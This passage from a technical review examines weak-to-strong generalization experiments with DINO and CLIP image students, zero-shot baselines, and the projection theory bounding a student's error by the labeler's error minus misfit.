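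Excluding the Bayesian method, accuracy with ViT-B/8 features ranges from 64.2% to 68.6% across these experiments. This 4.4-point spread is about as large as the effect of replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/8, which was 3.5 points in the original experiment and about 4.8 in the later one. A difference of a few points between two students is therefore weak evidence about their features unless both were trained equally carefully.

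### Experiments with more backbones

In a further experiment, Jeon and colleagues came closer to a systematic comparison by pairing two labelers, ResNet-18 and the very small SqueezeNet, with two students, a small DINO transformer (ViT-S/8) and a large DINOv2 transformer (ViT-L/14). They report PGR averaged over their image-classification tasks, which include unfamiliar images, so the values are much lower than on ImageNet alone.

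| Labeler | Student backbone | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DINO ViT-S/8 | 20.2% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-18 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| SqueezeNet | DINO ViT-S/8 | 14.2% | 17.7% |
| SqueezeNet | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14.3% | 22.3% |

With plain training, the larger backbone raised PGR by 7 points when ResNet-18 was the labeler and by almost nothing when SqueezeNet was. With the confidence loss, students trained on SqueezeNet's labels benefited more from the larger backbone. The effect of better features on PGR in this experiment therefore depended on both the labeler and the loss.

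The results include only the average PGR, not the accuracies used to calculate it, so they don't show how many points each backbone gained. The students differed in size and pretraining data as well as pretraining method.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used a wider range of frozen backbones: ResNet-18, CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and the large convolutional network ConvNeXt. Backbones could be labelers or students, depending on their relative accuracy on the task. One dataset was ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes and lets researchers control whether an object's background is typical for its class. They mainly measured gain as an average over all pairs, which shows how the data affect the gain but hides differences between backbones.

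They do report the benefit of one change in training for each pair. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they selected the images on which the student was most confident and retrained it only on those, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less severely. On ImageNet-9, this increased accuracy by an average of 11.7% relative to ordinary training. The increase was between 10.5% and 24.1% for pairs that included the masked autoencoder, and between 1.8% and 11.3% for the others. In these experiments, typical backgrounds were common in either the labeler's training images or the student's, but not both, so the figures may not apply to ordinary ImageNet. Still, such a change could alter the results of a comparison of backbones, because some pairs benefit far more than others.

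*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) reverses the design by keeping the student's backbone fixed and varying the labeler. The student was a linear probe on a small DINOv2 transformer, and the labelers were linear probes on four ResNets. The task was to classify colored handwritten digits from ColoredMNIST as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9.

Capturing almost all the variation between images took a similar number of feature-space directions for each of the four labelers (117 to 128), but the labelers differed in how much those directions overlapped with the student's. The overlap was equivalent to 6 to 7 shared directions for ResNet-18-D and ResNet-34-D, and fewer than 2 for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. PGR was higher with the labelers that overlapped less. The student's features were the same throughout, so PGR cannot depend on them alone. It also depends on whether the student and the labeler represent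 the images differently.

### Controls that would isolate the features' share

The most direct control would train linear probes on several frozen backbones, using the same labeler's predictions and equally careful tuning. The backbones should have the same architecture and number of features, so that they differ only in their pretraining. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of pretrained vision models, includes suitable base-size vision transformers. With correct ImageNet labels, linear probes reach 67.7% accuracy on a masked autoencoder and 79.7% on a CLIP model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Training probes for both on AlexNet's labels would show how much of this 12-point difference carries over to the weak-to-strong gain.

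The backbone with the higher ceiling may also group images better, so we would still need a matched pair, such as the two DINOv2 development models, to separate the two effects.

Another way to vary the features without changing the architecture is to use snapshots from a single pretraining run, as Yao and colleagues did for language models. Researchers could do the same with DINO, measuring k-NN accuracy at each snapshot and checking whether the weak-to-strong gain rises with grouping or only with the ceiling.

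A second control would give the student the labeler's architecture by pretraining an AlexNet-sized network with a self-supervised method and training a probe on its frozen features. Any gain would then come from what the network had learned or from the training procedure, not from a larger or newer design. Reusing AlexNet's own frozen features would reveal less because its final layer is already a linear classifier on them, so a probe could reproduce the labeler almost exactly and would be unlikely to beat it. *Vision Superalignment* includes CIFAR-100 experiments in which labeler and student share an architecture, but the students' features were not frozen, so changes to the backbone during training could have contributed to the results.

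The remaining control replaces AlexNet's real mistakes with random ones at the same rate. In the original experiment, the ViT-B/8 student finished 10.7 points below its ceiling of 74.9%. This may be because it had too few correct labels or because AlexNet's mistakes followed patterns that it could learn. If a student trained on random mistakes came close to the ceiling, the patterns would explain the gap. If it stayed near 64%, the shortage of correct labels would be enough to explain it.

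Burns and colleagues ran this comparison on features from a language model, using SciQ, a set of science questions. In one version, the labeler was a linear classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly by ignoring the rest. These students barely improved on their labelers. In the other version, the team flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those labelers. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels, although they used the same features as the students in the first version.

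In a related image test, *Discrepancies are Virtue* randomly flipped some of ColoredMNIST's correct training labels and found that PGR rose as the share of flipped labels grew. The flipping changed both how often the labels were wrong and how random the mistakes were, so the test does not compare two kinds of mistake at the same rate.

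## CLIP students and the zero-shot baseline

A student with a DINO backbone can't name any class until a labeler supplies the names. CLIP can name classes without a labeler because it learned from images paired with text that often names the class. A CLIP student that beats its labeler may therefore have been able to do so before it trained on the labeler's labels.

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran the weak-to-strong experiment with CLIP students on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes of common objects. The same classes appear in six domains that differ in visual style: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs ("Real"), sketches, and drawings from the online game Quick, Draw! The team treated each domain as a separate task.

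For each task, they trained a small vision network, the labeler, on the domain's training images with correct labels (33,525 images for clip art). The labeler then labeled four fifths of the domain's test images, and the student trained on most of those, about 27 per class for clip art. The team kept the remaining fifth of the test images for testing and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. CLIP's image encoder stayed frozen in all the results below.

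### Hard and soft labels on the same features

The simplest student was a linear probe on CLIP's image features, which the team trained in two ways. With hard labels, the probe learns only the labeler's top-ranked class for each image, using the standard cross-entropy loss. With soft labels, it learns to match the labeler's probabilities for all 345 classes. The table gives accuracies for both versions and for the team's own method, which uses class prototypes.

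| Domain | Labeler | Probe, hard labels | Probe, soft labels | Prototypes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.15% | 66.97% | 70.69% | 73.10% | 74.27% |
| Infograph | 31.71% | 30.55% | 35.78% | 46.14% | 50.84% |
| Painting | 67.90% | 64.90% | 68.28% | 71.80% | 72.24% |
| QuickDraw | 46.70% | 45.59% | 48.15% | 47.96% | 49.92% |
| Real | 85.10% | 82.69% | 83.66% | 85.41% | 85.34% |
| Sketch | 52.26% | 55.28% | 59.88% | 64.01% | 66.64% |

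The hard-label probe fell below its labeler in every domain except Sketch, and the soft-label probe beat its labeler in every domain except Real. Both probes used the same features and type of classifier, so whether most of these students beat their labelers depended on a change of loss that made an average difference of 3.4 points.

Soft labels keep the labeler's probabilities, which hard labels discard. Suppose ten pictures of cellos have nearly identical features, so a linear probe has to give them all the same answer. The labeler gives "violin" 50% and "cello" 45% on six of them, and "cello" 90% and "violin" 5% on the other four. The hard labels are six violins and four cellos, so the probe learns "violin". The soft labels average 63% for "cello" and 32% for "violin", so the probe learns "cello" and corrects the labeler's six mistakes.

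The soft-label loss also uses a temperature $\tau$, which controls how much the labeler's lower choices count. If $z_i$ is the labeler's raw score for class $i$, the target probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

and a higher $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement came from the temperature or simply from keeping the probabilities. The improvement does recur, however. It averaged 5.4 points when they trained CLIP's text prompts instead of a probe, and 5.3 points for probes on BLIP, another model that learned from images and text.

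The confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into the training target, did much worse here than on ImageNet. With a linear probe, the student trained with this loss scored 18.4% on Infograph and 30.6% on QuickDraw, both more than 13 points below the labeler. These two domains have the lowest ceilings, so the student's own predictions were probably often wrong.

### Prototypes that start from the class names

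In the prototype method, each class has one vector, its prototype, with as many numbers as CLIP's image features. The method works as follows:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase "a photo of a ..." with each class name into a vector. These 345 vectors are the starting prototypes.
2. The frozen image encoder turns a weakly labeled image into features.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the features and each prototype, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.
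4. It converts the 345 similarities into probabilities, using a temperature as above.
5. It compares these with the labeler's soft probabilities and adjusts the prototypes to reduce the difference.
6. After ten passes through the images, the student assigns each test image to the class with the most similar prototype.

Before the first adjustment, this student is exactly CLIP's zero-shot classifier. A linear probe normally starts from random weights and has to learn every class from the labels. The prototype method beat the soft-label probe by 3.7 points on average, and much of this gain probably came from starting with the zero-shot classifier. The paper has no run with prototypes that start from random vectors, which would have shown how much.

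Results with correct labels suggest how large the head start is. In *CLAP*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the features of CLIP's ViT-B/16 model with a few correctly labeled images per class. On Clipart, the probes reached 42.1% with one image per class, 66.8% with four and 74.2% with eight. The same model reached 71.3% from the class names alone, which is between the probes' accuracy with four and eight images per class.

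### Beating a labeler without learning from it

A student that starts as a working classifier can beat a poor labeler even if training changes nothing. One of the labelers that Li and colleagues used on Clipart, a small network called CvT-13, was 51.3% accurate. A CLIP model with a zero-shot accuracy of 67.6% is 16.3 points more accurate before training on its labels. With the learning rate set to zero, the student would keep that lead, and with a ceiling of 74.3% its PGR would be 71%, a strong weak-to-strong result by the usual measures.

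Zero-shot accuracy is therefore a necessary baseline for CLIP students, and it splits the gain into two parts:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{student} - \text{zero-shot}) + (\text{zero-shot} - \text{labeler})$$

Only the first part can come from training on the weak labels, because the second was there beforehand. For a linear probe that starts from random weights, the split doesn't separate what the student learned from what it already had, because the probe didn't start with the zero-shot classifier's accuracy. The baseline still shows whether training the probe was worthwhile, since anyone with the CLIP model could have classified the images using the class names instead.

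Li and colleagues say CLIP's zero-shot ability on QuickDraw is low, but they report no zero-shot accuracies for any domain. They also don't say which CLIP model they used for the main results. That model's ceiling on Clipart is 74.3%, below the 76.9% they report elsewhere for ViT-B/16, which suggests it was the smaller ViT-B/32. *Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives zero-shot accuracies for ViT-B/32, and Cai and colleagues give them for ViT-B/16. Both used the same "a photo of a ..." phrase that Li and colleagues used for their starting prototypes.

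| Domain | Labeler | Zero-shot, ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot, ViT-B/16 | Prototype student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Infograph | 31.7% | 41.5% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Painting | 67.9% | 62.7% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| QuickDraw | 46.7% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 48.0% |
| Real | 85.1% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Sketch | 52.3% | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.0% |

If the student was ViT-B/32, training on the weak labels raised its accuracy above zero-shot in all six domains, by 4 to 9 points in five of them and by 35 on QuickDraw. Its two largest gains over its labeler were 14.4 points on Infograph and 11.8 on Sketch, but the zero-shot model already had 9.8 of those points on Infograph and about half of them on Sketch. If the student was ViT-B/16 instead, training added less than a point on Sketch and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on Infograph.

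These comparisons are approximate because the teams may not have tested on the same images. The uncertainty is largest for Painting. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 59.3% for ViT-B/16 there, 7 points below the figure from Cai and colleagues.

The baseline changes the picture even more for OfficeHome, a smaller collection of everyday objects in four styles. Li and colleagues' prototype students beat their labelers there by 16 to 19 points:

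| OfficeHome domain | Labeler | Prototype student | Ceiling | Zero-shot, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 54.8% | 70.5% | 79.1% | 83.2% |
| Clipart | 50.5% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Product | 63.1% | 80.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Real-World | 67.0% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 89.8% |

The zero-shot accuracies from Cai and colleagues are higher than both the student's accuracy and the ceiling in all four domains. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports somewhat lower zero-shot accuracies for the same model, but they still exceed the student's in every domain except Clipart. Li and colleagues don't name the CLIP model in this experiment either, and a smaller model would have a lower baseline. If it was ViT-B/16, training on the weak labels probably made CLIP worse at most of these tasks, even though the gains reported for them are some of the largest in the paper.

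### Five labelers and nearly the same student

Li and colleagues also trained Clipart students on the labels of five different networks.

| Labeler | Labeler accuracy | Probe, hard labels | Probe, soft labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.2% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-26 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 60.0% | 64.7% | 68.5% | 72.1% |
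| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 72.5% |

(The paper marks the prototype results as BLIP's, but the ceiling it gives for them is the CLIP student's 74.27%, so this is probably a slip.)

The labelers' accuracies span 18 points, while the prototype students' span less than one. The students' accuracy may therefore come from CLIP and hardly at all from the labels. Zero-shot accuracy supports much of this interpretation. A ViT-B/32 model has a zero-shot accuracy of about 67.6%, so the prototype students improved on it by only 4 or 5 points. For a ViT-B/16 model, which has a zero-shot accuracy of 71.3%, the labels would have added about one point.

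But a student can be insensitive to its labeler's accuracy and still depend on the labels. If its pretrained features already group the images well, labels that are 51% accurate may identify the groups almost as well as labels that are 69% accurate. Li and colleagues did not include a run with shuffled labels, which would distinguish the two explanations. In such a run, the student's accuracy should stay near its zero-shot level if the labels hardly matter and fall sharply if the student depends on them.

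Feng and colleagues nearly provide another control, because they trained CLIP on its own guesses with no outside labeler. They first added the domain to the text prompts, as in "a clipart photo of a ...", which raised the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-B/16 on Clipart from 71.4% to 73.8%. They then had the model label the images and kept only its confident guesses. They trained on these guesses by adjusting a vector added to each class's text embedding, much as Li and colleagues adjusted their prototypes, while keeping both encoders frozen. This raised accuracy to 76.5%.

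Li and colleagues' student, a model of the same size, reached 75.1% on Clipart using a weak labeler. The comparison is inexact because the two teams used different prompts and perhaps different numbers of images, but it suggests that a CLIP student can close most of the gap between its zero-shot accuracy and the ceiling on clip art without a labeler.

The soft-label probes are better evidence about the image features because they don't start from the class names. Their accuracy depended on label quality, varying by 5.6 points across the five labelers. But the probe trained on CvT-13's labels was 14.6 points more accurate than those labels, and that gain didn't come from a zero-shot classifier that was already in place. The hard-label probes also beat the four weakest labelers, by 5 to 11 points, so hard labels don't always prevent a gain. These probes showed no gain with labelers that were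 67% to 69% accurate, which were much closer to the ceiling.

### A larger CLIP model

In another Clipart experiment, Li and colleagues compared two sizes of CLIP, the larger of which they call ViT-L/16. The large models that OpenAI released are ViT-L/14. Cai and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy in the second row on ViT-L/14, so it may not be for the same model that Li and colleagues used.

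| CLIP model | Labeler | Zero-shot | Prototype student | Ceiling | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.45% | 71.3% | 75.12% | 76.89% | 17.7 | 90.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 60.78% | 79.4% | 79.45% | 80.12% | 18.7 | 96.5% |

The larger model had a larger gain and a larger PGR than the smaller one, whereas the stronger DINO backbone on ImageNet had a larger gain but a smaller PGR. The larger model was 4.3 points more accurate as a student, but its labeler was also 3.3 points more accurate, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, so its gain was only 1.0 point higher. If the student's accuracy depends as little on the labeler here as it did with the five networks above, the larger model would have gained about 22 points with the smaller model's labeler.

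Zero-shot accuracy accounts for most of the high PGRs. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 closes 71% of the gap between its labeler's accuracy and the ceiling, and the zero-shot ViT-L/14 closes 96%. Training on weak labels added 3.8 points to the smaller model and essentially nothing to the larger one. Correct labels would have added only 0.7 points to the larger model, so label quality could have made almost no difference there.

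The soft-label probes again started without the class names. They reached 67.9% with the smaller model and 71.1% with the larger one, a gain of about 10 points and a PGR of about 54% in both cases. Both were still less accurate than zero-shot classification with the class names, the larger one by 8 points.

### QuickDraw, where the names hardly help

CLIP is poor at classifying QuickDraw images, which are quick line drawings. Cai and colleagues found a zero-shot accuracy of 22.6% even with ViT-L/14. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the drawings differ from CLIP's training data. Better prompts help a little. For this reason, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) includes prompts such as "a quickdraw of a ..." in its tests. Feng and colleagues raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 13.1% to 17.7% by naming the domain in the prompt. Then training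 the model on its own guesses, which had worked well on clip art, left its accuracy almost unchanged at 17.6%.

CLIP's image features contain much more information about these drawings than zero-shot classification with class names uses. With ViT-B/16, Cai and colleagues' linear probe reached 15.2% accuracy with one correct label per class, slightly better than using the class names alone, and 49.4% with 32 labels per class. The features therefore separate the classes moderately well, but a student has to learn from labels which drawings belong to which class.

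QuickDraw is also the only domain where the prototype method did not beat the soft-label probe, scoring 47.96% against 48.15%. In the other five domains it led by 1.8 to 10.4 points, with the largest lead on Infograph, where zero-shot CLIP is furthest ahead of the labeler. This is what one would expect if the method's advantage comes mainly from starting with the class names. With BLIP, the prototype method led by 1.7 points on QuickDraw, its smallest lead over the best competing method in any domain.

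The prototype student on QuickDraw improved on CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 35 points, so it clearly learned from its labeler. But it had to learn almost everything from the weak labels, and it beat the labeler by only 1.3 points. Its PGR was 39%, compared with 75% to 90% on Clipart, Infograph, Painting and Sketch. The ceiling was just 3.2 points above the labeler, however, so even a student that ignored all the labeler's mistakes could have gained very little. Training the labeler on far fewer drawings would leave more room for improvement, making it possible to test whether CLIP's features can filter out mistakes in a domain where its text encoder is almost useless.

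## Why a linear classifier can beat the labels it was trained on

A linear probe is trained to match the weak labels, but it can be more accurate than the labeler only if it disagrees with some of them. Those disagreements could just as easily make it less accurate. Whether they help or hurt depends on what the features can and can't express, and for a simple kind of training there is an exact answer.

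### The projection result

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number and train by minimizing squared error. Suppose the task is to score images, and the correct score is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. Let $t(x)$ be the correct score of image $x$, $w(x)$ the weak labeler's score, and $s(x)$ the student's score after training on the labeler's scores. The distance between two scoring functions is their average squared difference over all images:

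$$d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]$$

The labeler's error is $d(w,t)$, the student's error is $d(s,t)$, and the misfit is $d(s,w)$. The theorem states that

$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

so the student's error is lower than the labeler's by at least the misfit. It rests on three assumptions:

- Some function that the student could learn gives the correct score for every image.
- The average of any two functions that the student could learn is also a function that it could learn. Mathematicians call such a set convex.
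- Of all the functions it could learn, the student ends up with the one closest to the weak labels, measured over all images and not only those in the training set.

The theorem assumes nothing about the labeler, which can make any mistakes at all.

For a student with frozen features, the first assumption is that the correct score is a weighted sum of the features. This is close to linear separability but stricter. Suppose a backbone outputs a single number, which is 1 or 2 for cats and −1 or −2 for dogs. A threshold at zero separates the animals perfectly, but no linear function of that number gives all cats one score and all dogs another. Linear functions always satisfy the second assumption, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. The third assumption rules out early stopping.

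The proof starts at the student's function $s$ and takes a small step toward the truth, to $s + \lambda(t - s)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. By the first two assumptions, the student could have learned this function as well. By the third, it can't be closer to the weak labels than $s$ is:

$$d(s,w) + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)] + \lambda^2 d(s,t) \ge d(s,w)$$

Subtracting $d(s,w)$ from both sides, dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)] \ge 0$. The labeler's error contains the same expression:

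$$d(w,t) = d(s,t) + d(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$$

Since the last term can't be negative, the labeler's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit, which is the theorem.

Geometrically, the student is the projection of the weak labels onto the set of functions it can learn, just as the foot of a perpendicular is the point on a line closest to a point off it. With linear functions, $\lambda$ can also be negative, which moves the student directly away from the truth. Because $\lambda$ can have either sign, the last term must be exactly zero. The inequality then becomes Pythagoras' theorem, so the drop in error equals the misfit.

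### A worked example

Suppose three traits vary independently across a set of images: the animal's shape, the amount of grass behind it, and blur. Each trait has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so the average squared difference between two weighted sums of traits is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The correct score depends only on shape, so its weights are (1, 0, 0). The labeler learned the weights (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), which give shape slightly too little weight and include grass and blur when they should be ignored. Its error is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38.

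The student's features include shape and grass but not blur. Its best fit to the weak labels is (0.8, 0.3, 0), so the misfit is 0.5² = 0.25 and the student's error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The student avoids the mistakes caused by blur without any information about which labels were wrong, but it copies the other mistakes in full.

If the features also recorded blur, the student could match the weak labels with zero misfit, so its error would be 0.38 and the gain would vanish. Yet both students, with and without blur in their features, would learn the correct scores perfectly from correct labels. The table adds two more students with the same labeler. "Ceiling error" is the error after training on correct labels, and "gain" is the drop in squared error, not a difference in accuracy.

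| What the features record | Ceiling error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Shape, grass | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Shape, grass, blur | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Grass, blur | 1 | 0.64 | 1.34 | −0.96 |

The last student violates the first assumption, because its features don't record shape. It has the largest misfit and by far the worst result. Most of what it failed to copy was the labeler's use of shape, which was largely correct.

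With linear functions, one formula covers all four students. The labeler's mistakes, $w - t$, split into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student copies the first part and drops the second, and it also has whatever error it would have had with correct labels. Its error is therefore the ceiling error plus the part of the labeler's error it can express, which gives

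$$\text{gain} = \text{labeler error the features can't express} - \text{ceiling error}$$

For the last student, this is 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. The claim that pretraining makes mistakes hard to copy is about the first term, and the claim that it raises the ceiling is about the second. Adding a feature to a backbone can only lower the ceiling error, which increases the gain, but it can also let the student express more of the labeler's mistakes, which reduces the gain. If the new feature is uncorrelated with the old ones, it increases the gain only when the correct scores depend on it more strongly than the labeler's mistakes do.

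### Misfit in practice

Real features rarely contain a concept exactly, and real students train on a limited number of images. Charikar and colleagues therefore proved a second version for a student with ceiling error $\varepsilon$ that trains on $n$ weak labels. The guarantee weakens by terms of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Both terms are large, since a ceiling error of 0.01 can weaken the guarantee by on the order of 0.1, and halving the $n^{-1/4}$ term takes 16 times as many labels.

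Their experimental results were much closer to the ideal case than one would expect from these terms. In one experiment, the labeler was a 2-layer network and the student had 8 layers. The team pretrained both on ten made-up tasks with 2,000 examples each, froze the features, and ran the weak-to-strong experiment on 100 new tasks. The gain was almost equal to the misfit.

They then swapped the roles, so that the 8-layer network labeled data for the 2-layer one. Misfit, which had measured the student's gain, was now almost equal to its loss, because the labeler was nearly always right and disagreeing with it was a mistake. The same reversal happened with the original roles when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the larger network probably learned worse features than the smaller one.

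The team also tried to use misfit to choose a labeler. The student was MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, and eight much smaller models supplied the labels for three tasks, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves. According to the theorem, the student's error is at most the labeler's error minus the misfit, plus correction terms, so they picked the labeler with the smallest difference between error and misfit. On two tasks, that labeler produced the best of the eight students. On the third, its student had an error of 5.0, while the best student had 3.8. For some labelers the difference was negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the correction terms were not small here. The method also requires correct labels to measure the labeler's error. None of these tests used images.

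### From squared error to classification

Image classifiers usually output probabilities and train with cross-entropy, which breaks the second assumption. With two classes, a linear probe uses an S-shaped curve to convert a weighted sum into a probability, and the average of two such curves is generally not another such curve.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju solved the problem in two steps. First, they used the fact that squared error belongs to a larger family of measures, the Bregman divergences, which all obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality. Another member is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For this measure, the inequality requires the student to minimize the reversed loss that they used in their ImageNet experiment. If the first two assumptions hold, then

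$$\text{student's cross-entropy} \le \text{labeler's cross-entropy} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the labeler's.

Second, they averaged several linear classifiers. Averages of any number of classifiers form a convex set, and using only $k$ classifiers adds an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes. With their 100 classifiers, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is about 0.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies $\sqrt{c/k}$, but the guarantee is much looser for ImageNet.

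Lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose the labeler gives the correct class a probability of 30% and a wrong class 50%. If the student raises the correct class to 45% and leaves the wrong one at 50%, the cross-entropy on that image falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but the student still picks the wrong class.

In their image experiments, the ViT-B/8 student had higher accuracy, larger misfit and lower test loss than the ResNet-50 student on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That agrees with the theory, but it is only one comparison per dataset, and a link between accuracy and disagreement is partly unavoidable because a student has to disagree with its labeler to correct the labeler's errors. A student that corrects 15 errors per hundred images and gets 6 wrong that the labeler got right disagrees with the labeler on at least 21 images. A student that corrects 9 and gets 12 wrong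 also disagrees on at least 21, but it ends up 3 points less accurate than its labeler.

According to the theorem, the loss should have dropped by at least the misfit, apart from the error term, but it consistently dropped by less. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to the first assumption, since their students still had a substantial test loss after training on correct labels. To check, they replaced the correct labels with the predictions of the best student trained on those labels. The student's features can express these predictions by construction. Measured against them, the improvement followed the misfit much more closely.

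This check supports their diagnosis but provides little evidence about real gains. For linear functions and squared error, such a substitution makes the improvement equal the misfit regardless of the labeler's mistakes. Even a student whose features capture almost nothing of the concept would pass the check.

They also varied the number of classifiers from 1 to 100. As the number grew, the difference between misfit and improvement shrank on CIFAR-10 and all four text datasets, but not on ImageNet. They suspect that 100 classifiers are too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

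### Where the two models' features overlap

The projection result takes the labeler's mistakes as given. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) traces them to the labeler's features. In its analysis, the labeler and the student are both linear functions of frozen features, trained with squared error. The labeler learns from correct labels, so its mistakes come mainly from what its features can't express. The student then copies the part of those mistakes that its own features can express.

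Let $y$ be the list of correct labels for the $n$ images that the student trains on. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the part of such a list that the labeler's main feature directions can express, and $P_s$ does the same for the student. The average squared difference between this student's predictions and those of the same student trained on correct labels is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w)\,y \right\rVert^2$$

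$(I - P_w)y$ is the part of $y$ that the labeler misses, and $P_s$ keeps the portion of it that the student's features cover. The main directions are those in which a sample of images reliably represents images in general. The analysis assumes that the remaining directions are either very weak or behave like noise.

In one of the paper's examples, the correct label $y$ is a random number with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The labeler has one useful feature, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,z$, where $z$ is noise unrelated to $y$. Its best prediction is about $0.6y + 0.49z$, with an error of 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.40. The student's useful feature is $y$ itself, which can't express $z$, so the student learns $0.6y$ and has an error of 0.16.

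The student in this example also has a great many features that contain only noise. By combining them, it can fit the weak labels on its training images almost perfectly, including the mistakes. But the weights that fit those mistakes have almost no effect on new images, so the student's error on new images is still 0.16. Misfit has to be measured on new images because a student can have almost no misfit on its training images and still beat its labeler.

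Squared error can also understate the gain in classification. Suppose the task were only to predict whether $y$ is positive or negative. The student's prediction, $0.6y$, always has the right sign, so its accuracy would be 100%, compared with about 78% for the labeler. PGR would be 100% by accuracy but only 60% by squared error, because the only error the student copied was the labeler's tendency to predict values too close to zero, which doesn't change their sign.

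### Predicting results without labels

The formula contains the correct labels, which would be unavailable in a real application. Xue and colleagues therefore dropped $y$ and used the size of the matrix $P_s(I - P_w)$, meaning the most it can stretch any list of labels. This gives the worst case over all possible tasks. They tested whether it could predict the student's error in three experiments:

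| Student | Labelers | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | 3 on properties of molecules | Linear, frozen features |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | 2 on moral judgments | Linear, frozen features |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | 3 on questions and reviews | Full fine-tuning |

The measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error on all eight datasets, so labelers with a smaller value generally produced better students. Among the smaller labelers for Qwen-7B, the measure still predicted the student's error well, although model size, measured by the number of features, predicted it poorly.

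Computing this quantity requires choices, such as how much the features must vary along a direction for it to count as a main one. For Qwen-7B, the team tried several settings on each dataset and reported the best, but choosing the best requires knowing the students' errors. The correlation was still around 0.6 with the worst of those settings, so it did not depend entirely on this choice.

These experiments used no photographs. They also kept the student fixed and changed the labeler, whereas a comparison of pretrained image backbones would fix the labeler and change the student. The measure alone can't rank backbones because it describes only how far a student falls short of its own ceiling. A backbone with no useful features would score perfectly, since it couldn't reproduce any of the labeler's mistakes, but its ceiling would be no better than guessing.

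The measure could still be useful for comparing two backbones with similar ceilings. A natural test would be the pair of DINOv2 development models that have equal linear-probe accuracy but different k-NN accuracy. If grouping protects a student from its labeler's mistakes, the model with better-grouped features should have the smaller overlap.

### Mistakes that depend on the labeler's training sample

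Some of a labeler's mistakes come from missing features, and others come from noise in the limited set of labels it learned from. The mistakes caused by noise would have been different with another set of labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyzes this part of the error, called the variance, for linear functions and squared error.

Suppose the labeler's features vary in $d_w$ directions, the student's vary in $d_s$, and the two overlap in $m$. The labeler learns from $n$ labels with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and then labels $N$ images for the student. *Discrepancies are Virtue* shows that, if the labeler's features follow a normal distribution, the student's variance is

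$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n - d_w - 1}\left(m + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w - m)\right)$$

The student inherits all of the labeler's variance in the directions they share, and adding weak labels doesn't reduce it. In the labeler's other directions, the variance is multiplied by $d_s/N$, so it approaches zero as the number of weak labels grows.

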